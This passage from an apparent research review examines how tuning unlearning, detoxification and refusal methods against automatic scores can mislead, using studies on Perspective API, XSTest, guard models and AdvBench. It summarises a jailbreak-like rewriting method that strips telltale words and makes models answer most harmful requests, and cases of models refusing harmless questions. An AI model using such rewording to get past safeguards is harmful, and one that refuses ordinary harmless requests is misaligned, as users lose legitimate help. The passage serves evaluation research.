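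$$k(b) - k(r)$$

Diamant and colleagues measured something close to *k*(*b*) for the models they tuned, but not *k*(*r*). None of the other studies compares the two either.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) come closest to testing this in *RepSelect*. They ran 30 tuning trials on each of five common methods, including RMU, NPO and SimNPO, and chose the settings that left the lowest probability of a hazardous answer after retraining. The five still did poorly. Across 15 combinations of model and dataset, their new method reduced this probability 4 to 40 times as much as the best of the five. If common methods do badly even when tuned on the harder test, tuning on the wrong score can't be the main reason they do badly.

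Sondej and colleagues stopped every run once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text drifted past a strict limit. Within that limit, NPO and RMU hardly reduced the probability of hazardous biology answers on Llama-3.1-8B, even before retraining. The comparison may therefore reflect the limit as much as the methods.

*RepSelect* also contains the most direct hint that the choice of score matters. In early experiments with their own method, Sondej and colleagues found that longer runs made the model forget more before retraining, but the forgetting held up less well afterwards. Tuning on the ordinary pre-retraining score would therefore have led to a long run and a less robust model. When they tuned on the post-retraining score instead, their searches consistently selected only one or two passes through the forget text. However, Hu and colleagues found that longer gradient ascent on TOFU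 made forgotten book titles harder to recover, though gradient ascent also does more damage the longer it runs.

Tuning on a recovery test is possible, since *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also chooses its main setting by accuracy after retraining. But recovery tests can be expensive to repeat for every candidate. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) reports results on paraphrased questions and a language model's judgements, and one full evaluation costs about $180 in judge fees alone. It therefore tunes on a cheaper score and runs the full evaluation only on the selected models. Running it on the rejected candidates too would show whether the cheaper score had picked the wrong models.

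## What happens when a toxicity classifier is the score?

Tuning a detoxification method for a low score from a toxicity classifier may produce a less toxic model, or one that avoids whatever the classifier mistakes for toxicity. Most of the evidence on which happens concerns Perspective API, a free classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter the models' training text.

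### How RealToxicityPrompts works

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard test in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, with equal numbers from four ranges of Perspective score, and cut each sentence in half. A model reads the first half and writes 25 separate continuations of up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) each. Perspective scores every continuation from 0 to 1.

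Two metrics summarize the scores. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of each prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. The probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores above 0.5.

Both figures depend on the worst of 25 texts, which makes them sensitive to rare mistakes by the classifier. If each continuation independently has a chance *f* of scoring above 0.5, the probability of toxicity is

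$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^{25}$$

A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless text in 200 would therefore give a perfectly polite model a probability of toxicity of about 12%.

GPT-2, an early language model, had a toxicity probability of 0.88 on toxic prompts and 0.48 on the rest. Gehman and colleagues tried banning a list of swear words and slurs, which lowered these figures only to 0.81 and 0.43. So a simple filter does poorly here, unlike the name filter on TOFU. But the classifier, Perspective, was less reliable on model output than on human writing. Gehman and colleagues' own judgements agreed with it on 80% of a sample of GPT-2's output, compared with 88% of a sample of human-written documents.

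### Three ways to lower the score

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested three interventions on a model with 1.4 billion parameters:

- **Filtering the training data.** They removed documents that Perspective scored above a threshold and trained a new model from scratch. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.
- **Filtering the outputs.** The model writes up to four candidate texts. A separate classifier, built on the language model BERT, accepts the first one it scores below 0.01, or else the lowest-scoring of the four.
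- **Steering.** A method called PPLM adjusts the model's activations as it writes, towards text that a small toxicity detector rates as harmless. Welbl and colleagues chose its settings for the lowest toxicity with little change to the model's predictions.

The table gives the probability of toxicity, with the strictest threshold wherever they filtered the training data.

| Intervention | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
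|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Steering | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Training data filtered | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Outputs filtered | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Training data and outputs filtered | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

If all toxic prompts were equally risky, the fall from 0.87 to 0.08 would mean flagged continuations dropped from about one in 13 to one in 300. Steering added almost nothing once both filters were in place.

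The output filter, which leaves the model itself unchanged, did better than retraining without the flagged documents.

### What human raters found

Welbl and colleagues doubted that even lower classifier scores would mean much when scores were already this close to zero, so they had people rate the texts. They collected 300 continuations for each setting, and at least three raters judged each one. Few detoxified texts get high toxicity scores, so they included extra high-scoring ones and weighted the ratings to correct for this.

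The average human toxicity rating fell as the interventions got stronger, roughly in step with the average Perspective score. Raters also found the detoxified text about as grammatical and comprehensible as before. Most of the improvement in the score was therefore real.

When Perspective scored a continuation above 0.75, raters agreed that it was toxic far less often than the score implied, and the gap grew as the interventions got stronger. After strong detoxification, most of these high-scoring texts were false positives. However, the evidence for the most heavily detoxified model is very thin, because only three of its sampled texts scored above 0.75.

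Some of the errors are hard to explain. Perspective gave 0.95 to an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons, and 0.90 to a description of a beer. Other errors follow a pattern involving the word "gay", which appeared in 0.7% of the original model's continuations and in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. It appeared in 30.2% of the continuations above 0.5 from the model with the strictest training filter. Not all of these high scores were mistakes. One researcher inspected 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and the rest unclear.

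### Why false positives take over

A growing share of false positives doesn't require anyone to have exploited the classifier. Let π be the share of continuations that are toxic, *t* the share of toxic ones that the classifier flags, and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags. The share of flagged texts that are really toxic is then

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1 - \pi) f}$$

Suppose that *t* is 80% and *f* is 1%. If 10% of a model's continuations are toxic, then 90% of the flagged ones are toxic. If detoxification reduces the toxic share to 0.5%, only 29% of the flagged ones are toxic and the other 71% are harmless, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

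The score can become misleading if the researcher keeps tuning. In this example, only 29% of the texts still flagged are toxic, and the other 71% are harmless. A setting that stops the model from writing about gay people could therefore easily score better than one that makes it less insulting. This problem appears only after a period in which lowering the score did real good. Welbl and colleagues leave open whether lowering the score further would reduce toxicity as people judge it.

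Toxicity classifiers also miss some harmful text. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, wrote 250 test sentences, most of them meant to be harmful in ways that Perspective overlooks. The sentence "No one should live without water, electricity and schooling. Except for poor people." scored 11%. A detoxification method that replaced open insults with this kind of sarcasm would get a much better score without making the model's output less harmful.

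### The cost to text about and by marginalized groups

Welbl and colleagues measured side effects by prediction loss, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. The model trained with the strictest filter predicted ordinary web text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its loss rose by 34% on the documents Perspective scored as most toxic, but also by 7% on those it scored as least toxic.

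The rise was uneven:

- The original model predicted text about female and male actors equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, it was worse on text about women.
- Of the four ethnic groups tested, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss at first and suffered the largest increase.
- Tweets in African-American English were already harder for the model to predict than tweets in white-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

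The pattern fits the classifier's known errors. Perspective scored 27.9% of the African-American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the others, so a filter based on it removes a larger share of African-American English. Some of the damage may come from training on much less text. Training a model on a random 22% of the documents would show how much.

The classifier's bias also distorted how the result was measured. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, the filtered model had a probability of toxicity of 0.22 for African-American English and 0.14 for white-aligned English. Human raters found no such gap. Their average toxicity ratings were 0.02 and 0.04, a difference within the margin of error for 100 samples each.

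Prediction loss can miss this kind of harm altogether when the filter acts on outputs. Suppose that a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε. Welbl and colleagues prove that it can't raise the loss per token on a text of *n* tokens by more than

$$-\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

If a filter rejected all but one in 100 million texts that mention women, the loss per token on a 100-token text would rise by at most 18.4/100, or about 0.18. A filter could therefore almost silence a model on a subject and still look nearly harmless by this measure. The paper's own best-of-four filter raised the loss by no more than 0.13 for any group tested, but such a small increase is weak evidence that the filter does little harm.

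### How independent are two toxicity classifiers?

Welbl and colleagues filtered outputs with the BERT classifier so that Perspective would not both filter and score them. But they filtered the training data with Perspective, because it "most closely matches the target in automatic evaluation". That is a good reason if the goal is to improve the Perspective score.

The BERT classifier was trained on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that Jigsaw had people rate for toxicity, and Perspective was trained on similar material. Their mistakes are therefore likely to overlap.

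In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on how much the training data matters. They compared seven open classifiers with Perspective using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The one trained on Jigsaw's data reached 0.66, while the six trained on other data ranged from 0.01 to 0.47.

These low figures make the other classifiers look more independent than they are. Perspective flagged 56% of the texts, while the classifier with a κ of 0.01 flagged only 6%. Even if Perspective had also flagged all of those texts, κ would have been only about 0.10. Another classifier flagged 37.5% and could have reached 0.65 but scored 0.09, so it did disagree with Perspective about which texts were toxic. Several of these classifiers look for hate speech instead of general rudeness, so they may be more independent only because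 they measure something else.

Welbl and colleagues' human ratings allow a more direct check of whether tuning against a classifier makes it a worse measure of toxicity. If so, the classifier's scores should agree less with human ratings after tuning, and agreement should fall less for a second classifier not used for tuning.

| Rank correlation with human ratings | Perspective | BERT classifier |
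|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Training data filtered with Perspective | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Outputs filtered with BERT | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Both filters | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Both filters and steering | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The second row fits the prediction, since Perspective lost much more accuracy than BERT. The third row contradicts it, since filtering with BERT made Perspective less accurate but left BERT as accurate as before. Adding steering to both filters returned Perspective to its original accuracy. Welbl and colleagues also picked the texts partly by their Perspective scores, which could affect the two columns differently. On this evidence, a second classifier trained on similar comments may help a little, but it isn't a substitute for human raters.

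### A score that improved by itself

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective from time to time, often without announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored old texts to see what had changed. The number of prompts in RealToxicityPrompts that the classifier labelled toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, though the paper gives 49%.

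A researcher who compares new toxicity scores with older published ones could report a sizeable improvement that comes entirely from changes in the classifier. UDDIA, a detoxification method, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, but when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs a few months later, it was 23.6%. On HELM, a public leaderboard, rescoring the outputs of 37 models moved one of them from 35th place to 23rd. Pozzobon and colleagues advise rescoring every text in a comparison at the same time.

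Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, Perspective, will run only until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw accepted new usage requests only until February. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but those scores don't cover the output of new models. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights reported alongside them.

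### Newer judges and newer human checks

The obvious replacements have some of the same weaknesses. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and that OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that take their definition of harmful content from a written prompt. This makes them more flexible, but the evaluator's wording affects the score, so a fair comparison requires disclosing the prompt and keeping it fixed.

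An early test of a general language model as the judge gave mixed results. On Piedras and colleagues' sentences, GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt scored 0.61 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, while Perspective scored 0.08. But they had written most of the sentences to defeat Perspective, and they judged both models against their own ratings. On 1,000 examples from an existing hate-speech test, GPT-3 scored 0.52 and Perspective 0.48. GPT-3 also flagged 15 of the 18 harmless sentences that contained a swear word, nearly as many as Perspective, which flagged all of them. Current models may well do better, but a researcher would have to check that with human ratings of the detoxified text.

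Suau and colleagues made such a check for AURA, a method with no settings to tune. AURA measures how well each neuron's activity distinguishes toxic from harmless comments, as a number *A* that is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect. It then multiplies the output of every neuron above 0.5 by

$$\alpha = 2\,(1 - A)$$

so the neurons most closely tied to toxic text become almost silent. Across seven models, AURA reduced the probability of toxicity by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.2.

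These figures were open to doubt because Suau and colleagues had replaced Perspective with the open classifier that agreed with it best, and both that classifier and AURA's choice of neurons relied on Jigsaw's comments. They therefore had each model continue 100 prompts with and without AURA, and asked five people to rate each pair of continuations. The raters found AURA's continuations about half as toxic on average, so the classifier had not overstated the gain. AURA still left the probability of toxicity between 0.17 and 0.29, well above the levels at which Welbl and colleagues found mostly false positives.

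A simpler alternative to AURA switches off a chosen number of these neurons completely. Suau and colleagues tuned that number for each model, choosing the one that gave the lowest toxicity score while keeping the loss of fluency within a limit. On Mistral-7B, the tuned method lowered the probability of toxicity from 0.38 to 0.10, while AURA lowered it to 0.17. The human raters compared AURA only with the original models, so we can't tell from their ratings whether the tuned method's extra gain was also real.

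## What happens when refusals are the score?

A model can get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything. The score also depends on recognising refusals correctly and on testing with harmful requests that resemble the ones people really send. Refusals may still look safer to tune on than a toxicity score, because a reader can usually tell whether a model declined a request more easily than whether its text is toxic.

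### How to count a refusal

Searching replies for stock refusal phrases takes little compute but is error-prone. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives an example of a false alarm, a reply to a medical question that begins "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling" and then offers advice. Phrase matching also credits a model with a refusal when it says "I cannot help with that" and then gives harmful instructions.

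A judging model can be more accurate than phrase matching. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier called WildGuard agreed with human labels on 96.3% of replies, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. The judge in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) agreed with people on 95 of 100 replies. But *Think Before Refusal* (2025) used phrase matching and had people check the results, because a judging model may itself refuse to handle a harmless question that looks harmful.

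Even a few points of error can matter when choosing a method, because the error may not affect every candidate equally. *SCANS* (2024), which adjusts a model's activations to reduce over-refusal, reports that models may refuse in more fixed phrases after the adjustment, which would make their refusals easier to detect by phrase matching. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found the reverse problem in a base model, one not yet trained to follow instructions, where phrase matching put over-refusal at 0.4% and a judging model put it at 3.2%.

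Suppose that a list of refusal phrases detects 70% of a model's refusals before safety training and 95% afterwards. If the model refuses 60% of requests both times, its measured refusal rate would still rise from 42% to 57%. A researcher who tuned on this measure would be rewarding a change in how the model words its refusals.

### XSTest and the model that refuses everything

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, introduced an early test of over-refusal. It has 250 harmless questions that sound like harmful ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and 200 harmful questions for contrast. A model that refuses everything handles all 200 harmful questions correctly and none of the harmless ones. One way to deny it any credit is to subtract one refusal rate from the other:

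$$J = r_{\text{harmful}} - r_{\text{harmless}}$$

A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that answers everything. A perfect model scores 1.

XSTest also describes two cases that come close to selection by refusal score. Both involve a system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places before the user's messages. Like a learning rate, it is a setting the developer can change.

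Röttger and colleagues told the company Mistral about harmful questions its 7-billion-parameter model had answered. Shortly afterwards, Mistral created a version with a system prompt meant to make the model safer. This version answered fewer harmful questions, but it fully or partly refused 18.8% of harmless ones, up from 1.6%.

By contrast, the share of the harmless questions that Meta's Llama 2 fully or partly refused fell from 59.6% to 29.6% when its developers dropped its original system prompt. They did so after criticism that included an early version of the XSTest results. The improvement is probably real, because deleting a general instruction does little to fit a model to particular test questions.

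In each case, developers changed a setting after hearing about one kind of failure. In the Mistral case, the change reduced harmful answers but increased over-refusal, which is why a researcher needs to count both. Neither case involved a search over many settings, so they provide little evidence about what heavier tuning would do.

### Guard models on new prompts

A guard model is a classifier that flags harmful prompts, often before they reach the main model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points.

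These figures mix harmful and harmless prompts in different proportions. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the new ones were. Young's totals are enough to estimate how many harmful prompts each model caught. The last column shows a hypothetical classifier that flags every prompt.

| | Qwen3Guard-8B | Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, public prompts | 91.0% | 56.2% | 61.5% |
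| Accuracy, new prompts | 33.8% | 49.7% | 93.1% |
| Harmful public prompts caught | 90–91% | 49–51% | 100% |
| Harmful new prompts caught | 29–36% | 46–53% | 100% |

The different proportions explain almost none of Qwen3Guard's fall in accuracy but could explain all of Granite's, because Granite caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets. That consistency is weak evidence that Granite is a good guard model, since a classifier that flags everything is more accurate on both sets. Young proposes judging guard models mainly by how well they generalise to new prompts. But researchers who picked the model with the smallest fall in accuracy would choose the classifier that flags everything, because its accuracy rises by 32 points.

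Young reads the falls as a sign that the guard models had overfitted to public prompts or had seen them in training. But the new prompts may also be harder. Many of them present a harmful request as ordinary business or research, while the public ones tend to be blunt. In one published example, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access a vendor database. An honest employee could ask the same question, so a guard model that lets it through hasn't clearly made a mistake. Every model did worse on the new prompts, but harder prompts would cause that even without overfitting.

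However, uniformly harder prompts wouldn't normally change the order of the models. Qwen3Guard went from 6 points ahead of another model, Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, on the public prompts to 13 points behind it on the new ones. Overfitting could cause this, but so could Granite-Guardian flagging prompts more readily, which the new set hardly penalises because it has so few harmless prompts. Writing new prompts in the old blunt style would help to separate the explanations. If Qwen3Guard did badly on those too, difficulty would be a much less likely cause. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination.

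Young tested the models as their developers had released them, so the study shows a gap between old and new prompts but doesn't measure the effect of selection. One of its experiments shows how much room there is for selection. Young ran five guard models with seven instruction templates, and ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Choosing the highest-scoring template would have gained ShieldGemma-2B 6 points over its own template, and Qwen3Guard 1 point. Young gives these accuracies for all 1,445 prompts together, so we can't tell whether a gain on the public prompts would carry over to the new ones.

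### SSP-Bench and the fixed leaderboard

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) uses language models to generate new harmful prompts, many based on documented AI incidents. Five well-known models that had scored at least 93% on an existing leaderboard with fixed tests gave safe responses, usually refusals, to fewer than 70% of the new prompts.

| Model | Fixed leaderboard | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
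| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4 (fast version) | 97.0% | 68.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.8% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 3 (Flash version) | 93.1% | 55.5% |

Much of this fall may come from how Deniz and colleagues chose the prompts. They generated 4,656 candidates and kept 1,768, strongly favouring prompts that evenly split a separate panel of models. About half the panel fails on such a prompt, so scores well below 93% are to be expected.

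The scores also depend heavily on the judge. A second judge, LlamaGuard 4, rated the same five models 86% to 96% safe. It is more lenient partly because its policy doesn't cover some harms that Deniz and colleagues test, such as manipulation. The two judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

The leaderboard's ranking was almost uncorrelated with the ranking on the new prompts (Kendall correlation −0.02). Deniz and colleagues trace this to the leaderboard's safety score, which averages seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and two of whether a moderation filter flags its output. Using only the seven refusal tests raises the correlation to +0.67, so about five in six pairs of models come out in the same order on old and new prompts.

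This is fairly good news for anyone who chooses a method by its refusal score. As with the new ImageNet test, scores fell but the order mostly held, so a method that refuses more of the old prompts will probably refuse more of the new ones. But Deniz and colleagues compared finished models from different developers rather than many settings of one method tuned on the leaderboard. Heavy tuning could weaken the correlation between old and new scores.

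Averaging different properties is sometimes reasonable. HELM Safety, another leaderboard, averages refusal tests with XSTest. Deniz and colleagues criticise this too, because XSTest measures whether models wrongly refuse safe requests, which is a different property. But a model that refuses everything would top a leaderboard with only refusal tests. Reporting the two scores separately avoids both problems, though researchers still have to decide how to weigh them when choosing a model.

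That decision matters because, across the models that Deniz and colleagues tested, those that handled more harmful prompts safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. The last column of the next table adds the first two and subtracts 100, which is essentially *J* as a percentage.

| Model | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts answered | Combined |
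|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.4 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.3 | 67.8 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1 | 83.9 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.9 | 92.8 | 89.7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 93.8 | 96.3 | 90.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.2 | 96.8 | 90.0 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku is nearly tied for best in the first column alone, although it refused almost a third of the harmless prompts. The combined score ranks it last of the six, but equal weights are only one option. A developer who fears a single harmful answer far more than many needless refusals might reasonably prefer gpt-oss-120b.

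Adding XSTest to the selection rule may not prevent over-refusal. Models' XSTest scores correlated at −0.16 with their scores on the new harmless prompts, which is indistinguishable from zero. For OR-Bench, another over-refusal test, the correlation was +0.60.

### Words that give a harmful request away

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue that two of the most common lists of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, are full of words that make the harmful intent obvious. Someone with bad intentions would seldom announce a crime or ask how to avoid getting caught. Golchin and Wetter had a language model rewrite the requests to remove those words while keeping their purpose. Across ten models, the average share of requests that produced a harmful answer rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench.

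The rewriting sometimes changed a request's setting as well as its wording, so the missing cues don't explain all of the rise. GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the answers, but a few misjudged replies could not explain a rise of about 70 to 80 points. A rise that large suggests that the models' refusals of the original requests depended heavily on how those requests were written.

Röttger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from harmless questions, attributing over-refusal to models being too sensitive to certain words. A model that relies on alarming words will refuse to explain how to kill a Python process and may answer a harmful request that is politely worded. Tuning it to refuse more of AdvBench could increase needless refusals without helping it refuse polite harmful requests, and XSTest would catch only the needless refusals.

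Golchin and Wetter didn't tune anything either, so their study also shows only a gap. The models' developers may never have used AdvBench to choose a setting, and similar wording in their own safety data could have produced the same gap.

### How many prompts does a clean result need?

Suppose that a model refuses every harmful prompt on a list. How low must its true failure rate be? If it fails on a share *p* of such prompts, and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* prompts is

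$$(1 - p)^n$$

To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when *p* is 0.01. That requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

or 299 prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this long-established result from medical statistics to safety tests. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about ten times as many prompts, 2,995.

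Many of AdvBench's 520 prompts are near-duplicates, so they are not independent tests. Golchin and Wetter had only 207 left after merging those that were very similar. If all 520 were independent, a result with no failures would rule out failure rates above 0.57%. If only the 207 count, it rules out rates above about 1.4%, so AdvBench is too small to rule out a rate of 1%.

The formula also assumes that the prompts played no part in choosing the model. Suppose that a researcher tries 48 settings on the same 299 prompts and reports one that had no failures. If every setting has a true failure rate of 1%, each has about a 5% chance of a clean result. The chance that at least one of them is clean, if their results are independent, is

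$$1 - (1 - 0.0495)^{48} \approx 0.91$$

This is the winner's curse again. If the results for the 48 settings were independent, it would raise the risk of false reassurance from 5% to 91%. The real risk would be lower because the settings share the same prompts and would tend to fail on the same ones. She could keep the risk to at most 5%, however the results are related, by dividing the 5% among the 48 settings, which raises the requirement from 299 prompts to 684. That works only if she fixes all 48 settings before seeing any results. Otherwise she needs 299 fresh prompts for the setting she has chosen.

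Choosing between two good settings takes even more data. Kaur calculates that if one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, a test needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is about 23%. So when every candidate refuses nearly all of AdvBench, picking the one with the fewest failures is largely a matter of luck.

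## How can validation be kept apart from the test?

The method that scores best in validation may have won partly by luck, and the usual way to check is to test it on fresh questions. But a model can fail fresh questions for the same wrong reason that it failed the old ones, so a good final test may also need a different format, measure or evaluator.

### Separate questions

The simplest step is to divide the benchmark. Suppose a researcher tunes on 15% of WMDP's biology questions (191 validation questions) and reports accuracy on the other 85% (1,082 test questions). For a model with a true accuracy of 25%, the standard error is about 3.1 points on the validation questions and 1.3 on the test questions. If she compares 48 equally good configurations and their errors are independent, the winner's validation score will look about 7 points better than its true accuracy. The test result won't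 include that error, because she didn't use the test questions to choose the winner.

Because the validation set is small, the researcher will often pick the worse of two settings when they differ by only a point or two. Splitting the examples evenly between validation and test would bring the standard error to 1.7 points on each set.

The split between validation and test questions also matters. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so a random split puts the same authors in both sets. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026), a study of how to check unlearning tests, avoids this problem by grouping prompts by person, so a classifier that looks for a person's details in the model's activations never trains on prompts about that person.

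Chew and colleagues tune on training results alone and keep every held-out example for the final report. For each concept, they use five examples for training and ten for testing. Their selection score gives equal weight to three tasks (choosing an option, filling in a blank and writing an answer) and to questions with and without an image.

This protects the test completely, but it isn't a very good way to choose a configuration, because one that hides only the five training examples can get an excellent selection score, and the researcher won't find out until the final test. Splitting the same fifteen examples into five for training, five for validation and five for testing would reveal the problem earlier, but it would make the final result noisier.

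Testing on separate questions can reveal luck and overfitting to particular examples, but not a weakness that all the questions share. That is why Thaker and colleagues' classifier did as well on unseen WMDP questions as on the rest.

### Separate formats

Thaker and colleagues point out that anyone building a query filter has to look at some queries, and without a held-out set will look at the test queries. Validation and test sets often share a weakness because they share a format, so holding out a format as well would make the test harder to tune to. For example, a developer could tune the filter on four-option questions and test it on questions that need written answers or on two questions asked together.

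The new format should be one an ordinary user might produce. Thaker and colleagues limit their tests to coherent questions in the benchmark's language and on its topic. They exclude nonsense strings, automated searches for a successful prompt, and access to the model's weights. If a method fails under those limits, the failure did not require an unusually skilled attacker.

Testing a model in a second format can reveal knowledge that the first format missed. Chew and colleagues tested RMU on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text. Accuracy fell from 88.8% to 2.5% on multiple-choice questions with a picture of something the model should forget, but only from 86.3% to 83.9% when the question named the thing in words. The model still had the knowledge but had stopped connecting it with the picture.

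A researcher who tuned and tested on pictures would have reported almost total forgetting. Averaging the formats would also have been misleading, though less so, because the mean of RMU's six forget scores fell from 73 to 38, which looks as if about half of the knowledge had gone. The final report should give each format's results separately, even if the selection rule averages them.

A bad result in a new format may occur only because unlearning weakened the model's ability to handle that format. To check for this, the researcher should also ask retain questions in the same format and give both sets of questions to the original model.

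### Separate measures

A researcher can also choose by one measure and report another. Dorna and colleagues tuned on memorisation and utility and then reported privacy, and Welbl and colleagues did something similar with a second toxicity classifier. This helps only if the two measures fail in different ways, which is unlikely if both count matching words.

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) give an example of measures that do differ in *Revisiting the Past*. They fine-tuned the model OLMo-2-7B on TOFU and trained a reference model without the data on the authors to be forgotten. After unlearning, they had GPT-4o judge whether each of the unlearned model's answers was closest to the true answer, one of several wrong answers or the reference model's answer.

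| | RMU | Rezaei and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Forget questions: closest answer was not the true one | 92% | 84% |
| Retain questions: closest answer was the true one or the reference's | 94% | 82% |
| Forget questions: closest answer was the reference's | 8% | 42% |

The second column is for the version of their method that uses a checkpoint from immediately before the model learned about the authors. This version estimates the effect of the forget text on that checkpoint and subtracts that effect from the final model.

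RMU beats every other method in the comparison on the first two measures. On the third, it rarely behaves like a model that was never trained on data about the authors. Rezaei and colleagues explain that it often refuses to answer, and that a refusal could reveal whose data someone had asked to delete. That matters a lot to a company that promises to erase someone's records, though little to one that only wants to suppress the information.

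### A selection rule with a gate

Researchers who measure both forgetting and side effects still need a rule for combining them. One option is to reject every setting that does too much damage, then rank the rest by a single score. A rule such as "the sharpest fall with the least loss" leaves too much room for judgement.

Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, use a gate for activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations as it runs. They try to reduce toxicity, positive sentiment and sycophancy, and they tune only the strength of the steering, α. They try ten strengths for their own method and apply three rules to each:

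1. The model's MMLU accuracy on validation questions must be at least 99% of the original.
2. Its perplexity on validation text, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary Wikipedia articles, must be at most twice the original.
3. Among the strengths that pass, the one with the lowest target score on validation prompts wins.

In symbols, with *T* for the target score, *A* for MMLU accuracy, *P* for perplexity, and 0 for the original model,

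$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha}\; T(\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad A(\alpha) \ge 0.99\,A(0), \quad P(\alpha) \le 2\,P(0)$$

Only then do they run the winner on the test data. They divide MMLU's 14,042 questions in half by subject and do the same with 20,000 Wikipedia articles, so the gate and the final report use different material. (Two of their tables are exceptions, because they report accuracy on all of MMLU, including the half used by the gate.)

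A gate sets a limit on acceptable damage in advance, and anyone can check the result against it. But the search doesn't penalize damage within that limit, so it can select a setting that comes close to it. For sycophancy on deepseek-7b, the winning strength lowered the score from 57.0 to 14.9 while perplexity rose from 10.7 to 20.4, just below the limit of 21.4. The best rival lowered the score only to 37.4, but its perplexity was 11.4. Some of the winner's advantage may come from the extra damage it was allowed to do.

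A setting that barely passes on validation data may fail on test data. On the sentiment task, Tallini and colleagues' own method kept 98.8% of deepseek-7b's original MMLU accuracy in the final test, slightly under the required 99%, as we'd expect from noise and selection. On the same task with Llama-8B, a rival method, ITI, kept only 94.6%, which is too low to be explained by noise with about 7,000 questions. Perhaps they didn't apply the 99% requirement to ITI in the same way. A researcher who wants at least 99% in the final test should require slightly more during validation.

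The limits also need to suit the task. A gate requiring models to keep 99% of their original MMLU score would have rejected all ten biology models in Diamant and colleagues' comparison, including the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, which kept 98.1%. Truly removing dangerous biology might lower the score that much too, so a very strict gate can end up passing only models that suppress the knowledge or haven't changed. A gate based on MMLU alone would also still miss damage to neighbouring topics.

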